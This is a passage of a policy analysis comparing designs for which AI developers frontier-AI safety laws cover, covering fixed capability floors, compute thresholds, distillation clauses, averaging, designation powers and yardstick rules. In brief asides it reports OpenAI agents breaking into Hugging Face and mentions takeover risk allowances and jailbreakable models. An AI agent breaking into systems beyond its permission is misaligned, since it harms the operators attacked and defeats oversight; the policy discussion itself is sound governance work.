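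The fixed floor therefore shortens the follower's exemption from permanent to eight months. The follower gains even less than this suggests, because it has no model at 110 during those months. Under the distance rule, it could sell a model at 110, and later one at 128, without any duties.

A fixed floor also stops the leader from affecting whether other developers must comply. If the leader jumps to 118 in month 10, a rival at 111 still has to comply, whereas a six-point margin would have exempted that rival. Hiding a strong internal model no longer makes the rules apply to weaker competitors, and no developer can push another into the covered group by dropping out of it.

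One drawback is that a floor at 110 covers nobody for ten months, whereas the distance rule covers the leader today. The regulator could avoid this gap with a lower floor. A floor at 94 would cover the leader immediately and the follower from month two.

The follower keeps its other advantages. It can still copy the leader cheaply and use tests that evaluators developed while assessing the leader's model. A developer outside the law's reach can ignore a fixed floor as easily as a moving one.

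### Holding back below a line that stays put

Under a distance rule, a developer can stay two points below its best level indefinitely, because the line rises as fast as the developer improves. To stay below a fixed floor, it must give up more points every month. If the duties cost $50 million a year and each point is worth $20 million, holding back costs more than the duties beyond 2.5 points. The developer would then cross the floor halfway through month 20 instead of in month 18. If each point is worth $100 million, it would wait only two weeks.

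In general, a company holds back for K/(v × r) months, where K is the yearly cost of the duties and v is the yearly value of a point. A company that sells cheap models to undemanding customers might earn only $2 million a year from another point, and could stay just under 110 for about two years. This is much less worrying than holding back under a relative trigger, because the company's product stays weaker than the level the regulator chose.

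Models might cluster tightly just below 110, as French firms cluster at 49 employees, but AI developers would find it harder than those firms to stay below the threshold. A French firm can keep 49 employees for years without losing its customers to a firm with 60, while a developer that held its models below 110 could lose customers to rivals that improve every month.

### The trouble with writing a score into law

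All this assumes that 110 means the same thing in three years as it does today. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind Epoch AI's capability index, and it shows why that is hard to guarantee. They combined 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. For each model m and benchmark b, they assumed that

score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise with capability on that benchmark, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Fitting these values to all the results together lets the index compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

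The data don't determine where the scale starts or how large a unit is. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving every α. Ho and colleagues fix both the starting point and the unit by setting the difficulty and slope of one benchmark, WinoGrande. A statute that uses a score as its threshold would have to fix the scale similarly, or whoever maintains the index could move the legal threshold by updating the index.

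A legislature could instead define the floor as "at least as capable as" a particular model. The regulator would keep a copy of that model and run it through new tests alongside newer models. The floor would still work if the benchmarks changed, though a single number would still not show specialised strengths. Ho and colleagues found that their method predicted too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a programming benchmark and too high a score for several Claude models on one that uses images.

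Training compute avoids most of these problems, and a developer can estimate it before training starts, which helps to explain why legislators use it.

### Why a compute floor lets the follower through

Suppose the leader needs 10^26 operations to build its model at 110, and the law sets the floor there. By the time the follower reaches the same level, everyone knows how to train such a model more cheaply. If the compute needed for a given level falls sixfold a year, the follower needs

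10^26 ÷ 6^(8/12) ≈ 3 × 10^25 operations

It has a model as capable as the one that gave the leader duties, but at less than a third of the floor.

The sixfold figure is the central estimate from Ho and colleagues. They assume that capability rises with the logarithm of training compute, so that C = k × ln(compute) + b, where b captures the quality of the algorithms. To find k, they compared large and small models within three generations of Meta's Llama, because the models in each generation shared a training recipe. The average k was 0.168. They then calculated that b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The compute needed for a fixed level of capability therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

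The estimate is uncertain. The first two Llama generations give fourfold and fivefold falls, and the third gives a twentyfold fall, which Ho and colleagues find suspicious. The full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold. Ho and colleagues also assume that efficiency improves equally fast for small and large training runs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an earlier estimate of about threefold a year.

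| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Follower 4 months behind | Follower 8 months behind | Follower 12 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 6.9 × 10^25 | 4.8 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 6 times | 5.5 × 10^25 | 3.0 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 50 times | 2.7 × 10^25 | 7.4 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^24 |

Every figure in the table is below 10^26. When the leader only just reaches the floor, any gain in efficiency lets a follower match it while staying below the floor. The faster efficiency improves, the further above the floor the leader has to be before its followers are covered too. If efficiency improves sixfold a year and followers lag by eight months, the leader would need to have used 3.3 × 10^26 operations.

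These figures probably understate the problem for followers that copy. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate because some of those models' capability comes from compute spent outside the final training run.

The follower may still cross the floor eventually. If its training runs grow fourfold a year, as the industry's have, they reach 10^26 about ten months after it matches the leader's first covered model. That is month 28, when its newest model scores 120. With compute needs falling by a factor of a each year and training runs growing by a factor of q, the follower's duties begin

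ℓ × (1 + ln a / ln q) months

after the leader's. In this example, that comes to about 18 months, compared with eight under the capability floor. A follower that can't buy more chips, or chooses to rely on better algorithms alone, might never cross.

A developer that holds back also falls behind more slowly under a compute floor. Ho and colleagues found that the frontier was advancing by 0.55 units a year on their scale, and that better algorithms alone would have delivered about 0.3. So a developer that holds its training compute just below 10^26 can still improve at a little over half the frontier's pace. In the running example, it would take more than five months to fall 2.5 points behind its natural position, twice as long as under the capability floor.

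### Leading models that stay below 10^26

By December 2026, a compute floor of 10^26 did not cover some of the leaders' own models. Most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less compute. Kaplan credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in capabilities, though compute remains "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic clarified that the figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining, so it isn't low merely because Anthropic left that training out. In many cases the models used "considerably less" than 10^26.

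This doesn't put Anthropic outside the American state laws. The statement covers only most of its models, and one large enough model makes the company a frontier developer in California. In a reply to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov guesses that Mythos and Fable used more than 10^26 operations in training and that Opus 5.5 probably did too. California's duties for each frontier model, such as publishing a report at release, would still not apply to models trained with less computation.

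Nesov also guesses that Fable 5.0 needed about 3 × 10^26 operations and that methods developed since then have cut the requirement to a third. If so, a company with those methods could build a model as good as Fable 5.0 with about 10^26 operations. Kaplan says outsiders' guesses like these tend to be too high. If the true figures are lower, a follower could match Fable 5.0 while staying below the floor.

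In October, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that California's threshold would not cover DeepSeek's latest models, although US government testers had found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It warned that more efficient training could put riskier models below the threshold.

A compute floor keeps covering the same level of capability only if it falls as fast as the compute needed to reach that level. If that compute falls sixfold a year, a floor of 10^26 would have to drop to 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. Few laws allow for such reductions, and the FRONTIER Act would let officials raise the floor but not lower it. In California, the Department of Technology must report each year from 2027 on whether the thresholds need changing, but the legislature would have to make any change.

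*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, had recommended more flexibility (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). It calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advises policymakers to provide ways to replace the measure as well as the number. That now looks like good advice, since a falling compute floor has the drawback of covering every developer that uses a lot of compute badly, along with those that use a little well. In the simplified arithmetic used earlier for Kumar and Manning's thresholds, the number of new models covered each year rises by about nine annually under a fixed floor, and would rise by about 21 under a floor that falls sixfold a year.

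### Clauses meant to catch copies

Legislators have tried to cover highly capable models that didn't need a huge training run. Early drafts of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, set a threshold of 10^26 operations. They also covered models trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect "similar or greater performance" on common benchmarks compared with a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024.

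This was close to a fixed capability floor, because the standard stayed at what 10^26 operations could achieve in 2024, even if later models needed less compute to reach it. It would almost certainly have covered Kimi K2.5, which slightly outscores Grok 4 despite using far less than 10^26 operations.

The clause was hard to apply when Wiener wrote it because no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26, so a company had to guess how a hypothetical model would perform before training its own. Startups and investors also worried that startups would all reach 2024's frontier within a few years. Wiener replaced the clause with a requirement that training cost more than $100 million, which reassured small companies but exempted equally capable models that cost less to train.

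Newsom vetoed the bill anyway. One of his objections was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. The deleted clause would have met part of that objection. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Wiener still thinks Newsom should have signed the original bill rather than the narrower one he signed a year later.

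A similar clause would be easier to enforce now. Maldonado identifies Grok 3, from February 2025, as the first model above 10^26, so a regulator could use it as the benchmark instead of the imaginary one. The regulator would run the same tests on Grok 3 and on any new model that seemed close. It would still need access to unreleased models, and a rule for cases where a new model scores higher than Grok 3 on some tests and lower on others.

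New York instead looked at how a developer had made its model. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, covered models above 10^26 operations that had cost more than $100 million in compute. It also covered any model produced by "applying knowledge distillation to a frontier model", if the compute for that cost more than $5 million. Maldonado reports that amendments in March 2026 replaced both the distillation clause and the $100 million cost floor with California's language. The reason seems to have been consistency between the two states. Companies had pressed for a single standard, and Governor Kathy Hochul had signed the Act on the understanding that lawmakers would bring it closer to California's.

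New York lost only limited protection against followers, because the main duties applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. A company whose only model cost $5.6 million, DeepSeek's stated figure, would have exceeded the $5 million threshold but still escaped those duties. The $5 million clause mostly covered large developers that made smaller versions of their own models.

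The clause also left a gap, because it counted distillation as copying only if the original model was itself above 10^26 operations. By Kaplan's figures, most of the Claude models released in 2026 were below that threshold, so a follower could have distilled any of those without triggering the clause.

Enforcing a distillation clause would have required proving where a model's training data came from. The leader has records of who queried its model, but followers have hidden behind thousands of false accounts. The leader also has a commercial reason to accuse its rivals. The follower has the training data and a strong reason to withhold it. Even with that data, the regulator would have had to decide how much copying counts as distillation, because the internet contains so much text written by frontier models that almost any new model learns a little from them.

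A distillation clause also does not cover other ways to derive a model from a stronger one. Maldonado mentions quantization, which stores a model's parameters less precisely, and pruning, which removes some of them. Sparse upcycling turns a trained model into a larger one that uses only some of its parts for each query.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends a more general fix, which is to count all the compute a developer spends "upstream of the final AI system", partly to close the distillation loophole. If a company spends 2 × 10^26 operations on a large model and another 10^25 on a small copy, the small copy counts as 2.1 × 10^26. The paper also suggests that lawmakers might regulate developers or whole families of models to avoid repeating the same requirements for each version.

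That works well when a company copies its own model but badly when it copies someone else's, because the follower didn't spend the leader's compute. Its accounts would show only its own training run and the price of the queries. To cover that follower, the law would have to assign it some of the leader's compute, which brings back the problem of proving that it copied the leader's model.

Performance therefore seems the better test. It covers a follower whether it copied a leading model, stole the weights or found a cheaper method, and the regulator doesn't have to work out which.

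### A line that never rises

A regulator could combine a relative trigger, which is easy to set at first, with a permanent floor. On the day the law takes effect, the regulator would set the threshold by comparing models, as a distance rule does. The threshold would then stay at the level where duties first applied to anyone.

In the running example, that is 94, six points below the leader's 100. Of the original four followers, those scoring 97 and 95 have duties from the start, the one scoring 93 takes them on in month one, and the one scoring 85 takes them on in month nine. The follower eight months behind the leader takes them on in month two.

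The leader can influence the line only once, before the law takes effect. If it releases a model at 104 just before then, the line settles at 98 instead of 94. But if every developer gains a point a month, the higher line only delays each remaining developer's duties by four months. Under a distance rule, the leader could influence the line with every release.

The same idea could apply to individual abilities. Suppose a regulator first imposes duties on a model because it can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack. Every later model that can do the same would have those duties, even if attackers had much better tools by then.

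A fixed floor fits the reasoning behind safety duties better than a trigger that moves with the leader, but it isn't always right. Once software companies have fixed the flaws that a model at 94 can find, tests for that ability protect hardly anyone. A sensible version would let the regulator raise the line only when it finds that defences have caught up. The FRONTIER Act's review has a similar aim, but it can't correct a line that is too high.

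The drawback of a permanent capability line is that it would cover more developers as training gets cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year. Combined with the sixfold yearly fall in the compute needed, this makes a given level of capability about 7.8 times cheaper every year. A model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $13 million in a year and $1.6 million in two. If both trends continued, university laboratories and very small companies would soon be able to afford to train models that reach the line.

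The floor would also become harder to enforce. A regulator can watch the few data centres able to run a $100 million training job, but not everyone who can spend $1.6 million. The same paper concludes that, to detect training at a given level, governments would have to monitor more and more compute over time or monitor a great deal of it from the start. Kaplan's disclosure made backslashN worry that this problem is close. The post refers to Plan A, which proposes making algorithmic advances public on the assumption that governments monitor every cluster large enough to exploit them.

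### More models every year

Compute floors also cover more models over time. According to Maldonado, Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, so a floor that legislators set to cover a handful of systems would cover many more. Kumar and Manning's median of 81 by the end of 2028 falls between those figures.

Kaplan's disclosure is a reason to think such projections are too high. They depend partly on outside estimates of training compute, which have been too high for Claude. When the Carnegie Endowment wrote that only a few models exceeded 10^26, it expected the other major developers to exceed it soon. More than a year later, most new Claude models still hadn't. The number of models above 10^26 will probably keep rising, but perhaps more slowly than forecast, because better algorithms let developers avoid very large training runs.

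Two hundred models would come from fewer than 200 companies, since each large developer releases several a year. The regulator's workload depends on both numbers. If a regulator visited 30 developers as thoroughly as METR visited Anthropic, the work would take nearly 16 person-years. Maldonado makes the related point that a regime covering a wide category of models is no longer an exceptional regime for exceptional models.

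The cost is hardest on small companies, since duties that cost $5 million a year would take a quarter of the revenue of a company that earns $20 million. A revenue or spending test solves this by exempting them, but it also restores much of the advantage of following. A follower that distils a leading model spends less on research, and one that releases its model for free download may earn very little from it. Either could have a model well above the capability floor and still fall below the financial threshold.

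Lawmakers could protect small companies by lightening their duties instead of removing them. A company with $20 million in revenue might run a standard set of tests provided by the government, while a large one pays for independent evaluators. California may be moving in this direction. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations in November for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow, with independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. If "all" is literal, a developer gains nothing by following, because there is no trigger to avoid. But the announcement also refers to independent oversight of "powerful AI models", so the state may still need to decide which models are powerful.

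Bringing a developer under a law achieves little if the law's duties have a high threshold. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, California said the incident didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho describes. A follower that crossed a floor under the same law could cause a similar break-in and not have to report it either.

A floor also becomes politically fragile as it covers more companies. Each year more companies have a reason to ask for a higher threshold, as the largest American banks now do for their surcharge, while the people the duties protect rarely organise. Maldonado wants Congress to have CAISI develop a "dynamic definition", based on capabilities relevant to the risks and updated as technology advances. If the updates follow the risks, the definition could work like a floor that rises only when defences improve. But if they follow the frontier, as her concern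 to keep the category small suggests, followers would be exempt again.

Raising the floor regularly could be worse than an ordinary distance rule. Suppose the regulator starts with a floor of 110 and raises it by 12 points every year to keep up with progress. The leader reaches 110 in month 10, but in month 12 the floor rises to 122, which the leader doesn't reach until month 22. The leader has duties for two months in every twelve, and the follower eight months behind never has any.

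## Whether better ranking rules reduce gaming

A legislature may still prefer a relative trigger because it keeps the covered group small without regular amendments. The legislature can then try to fix how models are ranked, but most of the available fixes make one kind of gaming harder and another easier.

### A wider margin or a longer list

The simplest fix is to cover more developers. If the regulator in the running example doubles the margin from six points to 12, today's line drops from 94 to 88. The follower eight months behind, at 92, now has duties and keeps them as long as its lag stays the same. Even if a point is worth only $20 million, getting below 88 would cost the follower at least $80 million a year, so it won't hold back to save $50 million.

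A follower 14 months behind starts at 86, and the wider margin exempts it for good. It reaches 110 in month 24, when the line is at 112, and can sell that model without the duties that the leader had at the same level in month 10. The wider margin does at least ensure a delay, because the leader gains a point a month and an exempt follower therefore reaches each level more than a year after the leader did.

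A 12-point margin would cover most of the best open-weight developers today. Epoch AI finds that the top score on its capability index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, which is close to the pace in the running example. At that rate, the top score rises 12 points in about ten months, and most estimates put open-weight models four to eight months behind the leading models.

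A fixed margin in points covers less time when the field speeds up. A separate Epoch AI analysis found that the top score had grown almost twice as fast over the most recent two years as over the previous two. At the earlier pace, 12 points would have equaled nearly 20 months of progress. If the whole field now accelerated as much as METR estimates that Anthropic did in 2026, 12 points would equal about five and a half months, and a follower eight months behind would be exempt again. A margin set at 12 months instead of 12 points would still cover that follower.

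A wider margin also means more work for the regulator. In the simplified arithmetic for compute thresholds, if the largest run takes 15 per cent of the year's training compute, widening the margin from a factor of ten to 100 raises the number of new models covered each year from about 15 to about 31.

A ranking rule can be fixed similarly by raising N, the number of developers it covers. In the contest between developers A (at 96) and B (at 95.5), covering the top four instead of the top three would end the undercutting. B would be the last covered developer, and to fall below the next one, at 90, it would have to give up more than $110 million to save $50 million. This works only because the gap between the fourth and fifth developers is wide. If the fifth developer improved to 94, it would be only 1.5 points behind B, and a new contest would begin. The best N depends on where the gaps are,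 which can change with every release.

### Ranking companies instead of models

In a June paper, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that a frontier AI statute should cover large AI developers rather than models or uses, because American law has regulated corporations for centuries, often with considerable success. It doesn't propose this as the only way to regulate AI. A relative trigger could take this approach by ranking each company by its best model and applying the duties to everything the company makes.

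This would stop a leading developer from using an expensive flagship model to exempt its own cheaper products from the rules, because those products would stay covered after the threshold rose above them.

Covering the whole company also makes the duties more expensive, which gives developers near the line more reason to stay below it. Suppose the duties cost $50 million for a company's best model and $20 million for each of three others, so the company saves $110 million by staying below the line. If holding back its best model costs $20 million per point, the company would do so when that model would otherwise be less than 5.5 points above the line. If the rule covered only the best model, that distance would be 2.5 points.

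The regulator could instead rank companies by research spending, which a company can't cut without slowing its own progress. But a company that copies the leader needs to spend less on research, so it would rank too low for how capable its models are. Any company-level ranking also has to treat affiliates as one company.

### Averages and past reference dates

An AI regulator could make the line less sensitive to a single release by using yearly averages, as bank regulators want to do. Suppose the line is six points below the leader's average score over the past 12 months. If that average is 94, the line is at 88. If the leader then suddenly gains four points, the line rises by an extra third of a point a month for a year instead of four points at once, so rivals just above the line keep their duties for longer.

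The regulator should compare each follower's best current model with an average of the leader's past scores, and should not average the followers' scores as well. Suppose a follower at 85 copies the leader's methods and jumps to 97, then gains a point a month like everyone else. After the jump, it is only three points behind the leader, but its average over the past year is 79. That average takes nine months to catch up with the line, and the follower has no duties until then.

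A past reference date also delays the effect of a new release. With a six-point margin, the leader's rise from 110 to 114 immediately freed a rival at 105 from its duties. If the margin is measured from the leader's score six months ago, the rival keeps its duties for another six months. The regulator also has more time to find out about models that the leader hasn't released.

But a past date makes it easier to stay just below the line, because everyone knows where the line will be. In the earlier example, a developer that had to give up two points, and a third as a buffer against a surprise, lost $60 million to save $50 million. If it already knows next month's line, it doesn't need the buffer, so it loses only $40 million and comes out ahead. American banks, whose method 2 boundaries are fixed, tend to cluster just below them, which suggests this is a real drawback.

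A rule can also use a past date to limit a company based on its own earlier models. Lifland and colleagues suggested letting companies automate AI research only with models at least nine months old. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) also allows a version based on capability, under which a company could use only AIs no more capable than those it had trained a set number of months earlier.

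With a nine-month delay, a covered follower now at 92 could use a model at 83, and no rival can change that limit. However, a company would have a reason to train a strong model as early as possible so that the nine months start sooner. elifland and romeo consider a cap on research compute about as good as the delay or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two.

### Coverage that lasts

A developer behind the leaders that releases a model every six months can gain and lose its duties between releases. Lifland (2026) notes in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a slowdown tied to risk assessments or capability thresholds could similarly apply to a company one week and not the next. The regulator could prevent this by keeping a developer covered for three years after it last crossed the cutoff.

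The follower that had duties for two months in every six would then have them all the time. A leader's new release would no longer immediately end a rival's duties, and evaluators would keep their access long enough to notice if a developer's reported scores stopped making sense.

The drawback is that crossing the line even briefly becomes much more expensive. Suppose a developer could be one point above the line for a year before it falls back, and that point is worth $100 million. Without lasting coverage, it pays $50 million in duties and earns the $100 million. With three extra years of duties, it pays $200 million in total, so it holds back. Leaving interest aside, if coverage lasts T extra years, holding back for that one year pays when

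v × g < K × (1 + T)

An established leader that expects to stay covered anyway faces no extra burden. The burden falls on companies that might enter the leading group for a year or two, and some of them would decide not to try.

Under a ranking rule, lasting coverage also lets developers hurt each other cheaply. A could delay an upgrade so that it scored just under B for one month, which would cost A less than $1 million at $20 million a point. A would save nothing, since its own coverage continues, but B would move into third place and take on three years of duties costing about $150 million. The regulator could make this much harder by starting a developer's duties only after it has ranked in the top three for six months.

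The regulator could also make coverage permanent for the model rather than the developer. The leader's model at 100 would then stay covered however old it became. But the follower eight months behind would reach 100 when the line was at 102, so it could release an equally capable model with no duties.

### Duties that grow by degrees

Developers hold back because a small gain in capability can trigger all the duties at once. Suppose the duties instead begin 12 points behind the leader, at 88, and cost $5 million more for each point above that, up to $50 million at 98. A developer at 96 then pays $40 million, and the follower at 92 pays $20 million.

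A developer now saves $5 million for each point it gives up, so none would hold back if a point is worth $20 million. With a single step at 94, every developer less than 2.5 points above 94 would have held back.

The slope deters companies from holding back only if it is long enough. If the duties reach their full cost K over W points, giving up one point on the slope saves K/W, so holding back pays only when v, the amount a company earns from each point, is less than K/W. A company that sells cheap models to undemanding customers and earns only $2 million from each point would still drop from 96 to 88, losing $16 million to save $40 million.

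Under gradual duties, the leader's score also affects more rivals' costs. In the running example, each point the leader gains saves the three followers at 97, 95 and 93 a total of $15 million, and they pay $15 million more if it hides a point. Each of those followers can save $5 million by understating its own score by one point. Small distortions would probably become more common, though a single point would not change any developer's costs by $50 million.

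French firms and Japanese carmakers cluster around points where their rules change sharply, which supports making each change smaller. The Federal Reserve has proposed narrower bands for bank capital to do this, but they haven't taken effect. An AI regulator can ask for more tests or longer visits as a model gets closer to the frontier. A licence is harder to scale, though the waiting time could grow from a week to three months.

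### A power to designate

Even if the formula is carefully written, a company can look for arrangements that technically keep it below the cutoff. The regulator could have the power to designate such a company, which would then have the same duties as companies above the cutoff.

This makes holding back a gamble. If a company gives up g points and there is a chance q that the regulator designates it anyway, holding back pays only when

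v × g < (1 − q) × K

A developer that gives up $40 million to save $50 million is therefore deterred by anything more than a one-in-five chance of designation.

The power would be hard to use against a company that trained a smaller model, since the company could say, often truthfully, that it was saving money. The regulator would have a better case against a group that moved its best model to an affiliate just before a test. Westover and Sheffield (2026) face a similar problem in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, where they consider which computing work to restrict. They want a definition that still slows AI progress when companies "adjust or reframe their activities" to escape it, and they would rather restrict some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI. Used for designation, that approach would catch more evasion but also more companies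 that weren't evading anything.

LawAI suggests limiting what a regulator can bring under a law by including a purpose clause, which states the law's intended scope. Without one, a law about extreme risks might cover mundane chatbots. One ground for coverage in LawAI's sample wording is that a model is among the "most advanced models to date in at least one domain". A regulator could use that ground to designate a biology model that scores poorly on a general index, but not a follower that is eight months behind in every domain. A purpose clause built on that ground alone would therefore not reduce the advantage of copying.

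Designation also lets officials punish a company they dislike. Lifland and colleagues raise this concern about case-by-case risk assessments and note that a uniform compute limit is much harder to abuse in this way. A secret standard makes such abuse harder to spot. Divergent Compute's *OPEC for Tokens?* describes a classified benchmark for "covered frontier models" that was due on 1 August under the 2026 executive order. Secrecy makes it harder for a developer to stay just below the threshold, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether officials have set the threshold just above what smaller laboratories can do. Divergent Compute would take such a threshold as a sign that the leading companies had shaped the rule.

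### Judging each firm only against the others

All these fixes still leave the leader with some control over its rivals' cutoffs. Regulators of local monopolies face a related problem, because a firm has little reason to cut costs if the regulator bases its prices on what it spends. *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (Shleifer, 1985) proposed basing each firm's price on the costs of identical firms elsewhere.

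Suppose five hospitals each treat a condition for $10,000, and the regulator pays each one the average cost of the other four. A hospital that cuts its cost to $9,000 still receives $10,000 and keeps the $1,000 it saved. If the average included its own cost, its payment would fall to $9,800 and it would keep only $800. In Shleifer's model, each firm cuts costs by the amount that is best for society. The method can also allow for observable differences between firms. Shleifer considered Medicare's payments to hospitals by type of case very similar to this method.

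An AI regulator could similarly compare each developer with its rivals' average score. Suppose the rule covers any developer that scores above the average of the other four.

| Developer's score today | Its line today | Covered? | Its line if the leader gains 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (leader) | 92.5 | yes | 92.5 |
| 97 | 93.25 | yes | 94.25 |
| 95 | 93.75 | yes | 94.75 |
| 93 | 94.25 | no | 95.25 |
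| 85 | 96.25 | no | 97.25 |

The leader can't move its own line, but its four-point gain raises every rival's line by one point. Under a distance rule, the same gain would raise them by four points. But the other developers can now move their rivals' lines too. If the developer at 85 went out of business, the line for the one at 95 would rise to about 96.7 and its duties would end, although no model had become safer.

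Shleifer's firms gain by outperforming the others, but this trigger imposes duties on a developer that does so. The developer at 95 can still avoid those duties by giving up slightly more than 1.25 points, which costs it about $25 million and saves it $50 million. A yardstick therefore does not stop developers from holding back.

Comparing each developer with the average of the others is more useful for setting what covered developers must do. If five developers block 99, 97, 96, 94 and 90 per cent of dangerous requests, and each must match the average of the other four, the best one must block 94.25 per cent. Improving to 99.9 per cent wouldn't change its own requirement, which removes the ratchet effect and leaves the developer no reason to hide a better safeguard. But the improvement would raise each rival's requirement by about 0.2 percentage points, so the leader can still raise its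 rivals' costs.

*Dynamic Yardstick Regulation* supports using yardsticks against the ratchet effect, which arises because a regulator can't credibly promise to ignore what it learns about a firm. The paper shows that this inability stops mattering when regulated firms compete to some extent and their private information is correlated. But if what a firm can be asked to pay is limited, a series of short-term contracts no longer works as well as a binding long-term promise.

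*Regulating Oligopolistic Competition* (Yang and Zentefis, 2023) proposes a more recent design that also includes payments. The regulator caps each firm's price according to its competitors' posted prices, and taxes or subsidises the firms. An AI trigger has no such payments, so these results don't carry over directly. A yardstick would also fail if the firms agreed to keep their safeguards weak, which is easier for five developers than for thousands of hospitals.

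### Which companies a slowdown would cover

Which companies a rule covers matters most when the rule requires them to slow down. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies record all their computing work, classify it by whether it makes AI more capable, and publish the share in each category, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the figures. Companies would then move compute from capabilities research to serving customers and safety work. In the blog version, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15 per cent of compute from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid AI self-improvement, by a year.

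Dean and Larsen address their main proposal to AI companies in general and discuss the scope of a slowdown limited to frontier companies separately in an appendix. In their example, a company that isn't slowing down spends 64 per cent of its compute on capabilities research. If the leader has 100 units of compute and cuts that share to 15 per cent, it has 15 units left for this research. An exempt company that still spends 64 per cent would match that with only about 23 units of compute in total.

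A threshold of about a quarter of the leader's compute would therefore let smaller companies carry on without giving them more research compute than the leader. A relative test suits a slowdown better than it suits safety duties, because a slowdown is meant to restrain whoever would otherwise push the frontier forward. But it can't solve the problem of foreign rivals. Parrack estimates that a Chinese counterpart has about 29 per cent of a leading American company's compute. If it spent 64 per cent of that on capabilities research, it would have more than 18 units for that research, compared with the leader's 15.

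An exempt company could also do research on behalf of a covered one. Dean and Larsen list using outside compute and misclassifying research among the attacks that worry them most, and recommend that companies state in their reports that they do neither. Lifland and colleagues propose that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks limits on inputs such as compute look fairly easy to game. Dean and Larsen accept that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but argue that stronger audits could keep the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried hard to cheat.

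Other proposals from 2026 define the boundary less clearly. Lifland and colleagues apply their rules to "frontier AI companies" and assume there are three when they calculate how much risk each could take. Their example allows each company roughly a 1 per cent chance per month of causing an irreversible AI takeover. If a fourth company joined and the total stayed the same, each company's allowance would fall to about 0.75 per cent, so even this rule could make one company's duties depend on another's success. The common limits that Kaplan discusses don't depend on rank, because each company would apply them to its own models.

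### How the designs compare

In the table, E marks entries based at least partly on evidence from AI or banking, and R marks entries based on reasoning alone. Even the evidence for the E entries is indirect, because no AI regulator has tested these fixes.

| Design | Staying behind | Copying | Understating | Shifting the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wider margin | Tempts weaker developers instead (R) | Covers most current open-weight leaders, but not longer lags (E) | Little change (R) | Little change (R) |
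| Larger N | Helps if the cut falls in a wide gap (R) | Covers a few more followers (R) | Little change (R) | A developer that drops out still pulls in the next (R) |
| Companies instead of models | Stronger temptation, because duties cost more (R) | Worse if the ranking uses spending (R) | Worse unless affiliates count together (R) | Leader can't free its own cheaper models (R) |
| Yearly averages | Brief dips save little (E) | Worse if followers' scores are averaged too (R) | Little change (R) | Slower effect on rivals (R) |
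| Past reference date | Easier, because the line is known (E) | Still covers short lags if progress speeds up (R) | More time to find hidden models (R) | Effect on rivals comes later (R) |
| Lasting coverage | Stops brief dips but discourages entry (R) | Little change for followers that never cross (R) | Harder once covered, more tempting before (R) | Rivals stay covered, but a ranking rule lets one trap another (R) |
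| Gradual duties | Weaker temptation if the slope is long enough (E) | Lets the regulator cover followers lightly (R) | Less at stake, for more developers (R) | Smaller effect on more rivals (R) |
| Power to designate | Riskier, but hard to prove (R) | Depends on the purpose clause (R) | Helps against split companies (R) | Little change (R) |
| Yardstick | Little change (R) | Little change (R) | A false score moves rivals' lines less (R) | Own line fixed, rivals' lines still move (R) |
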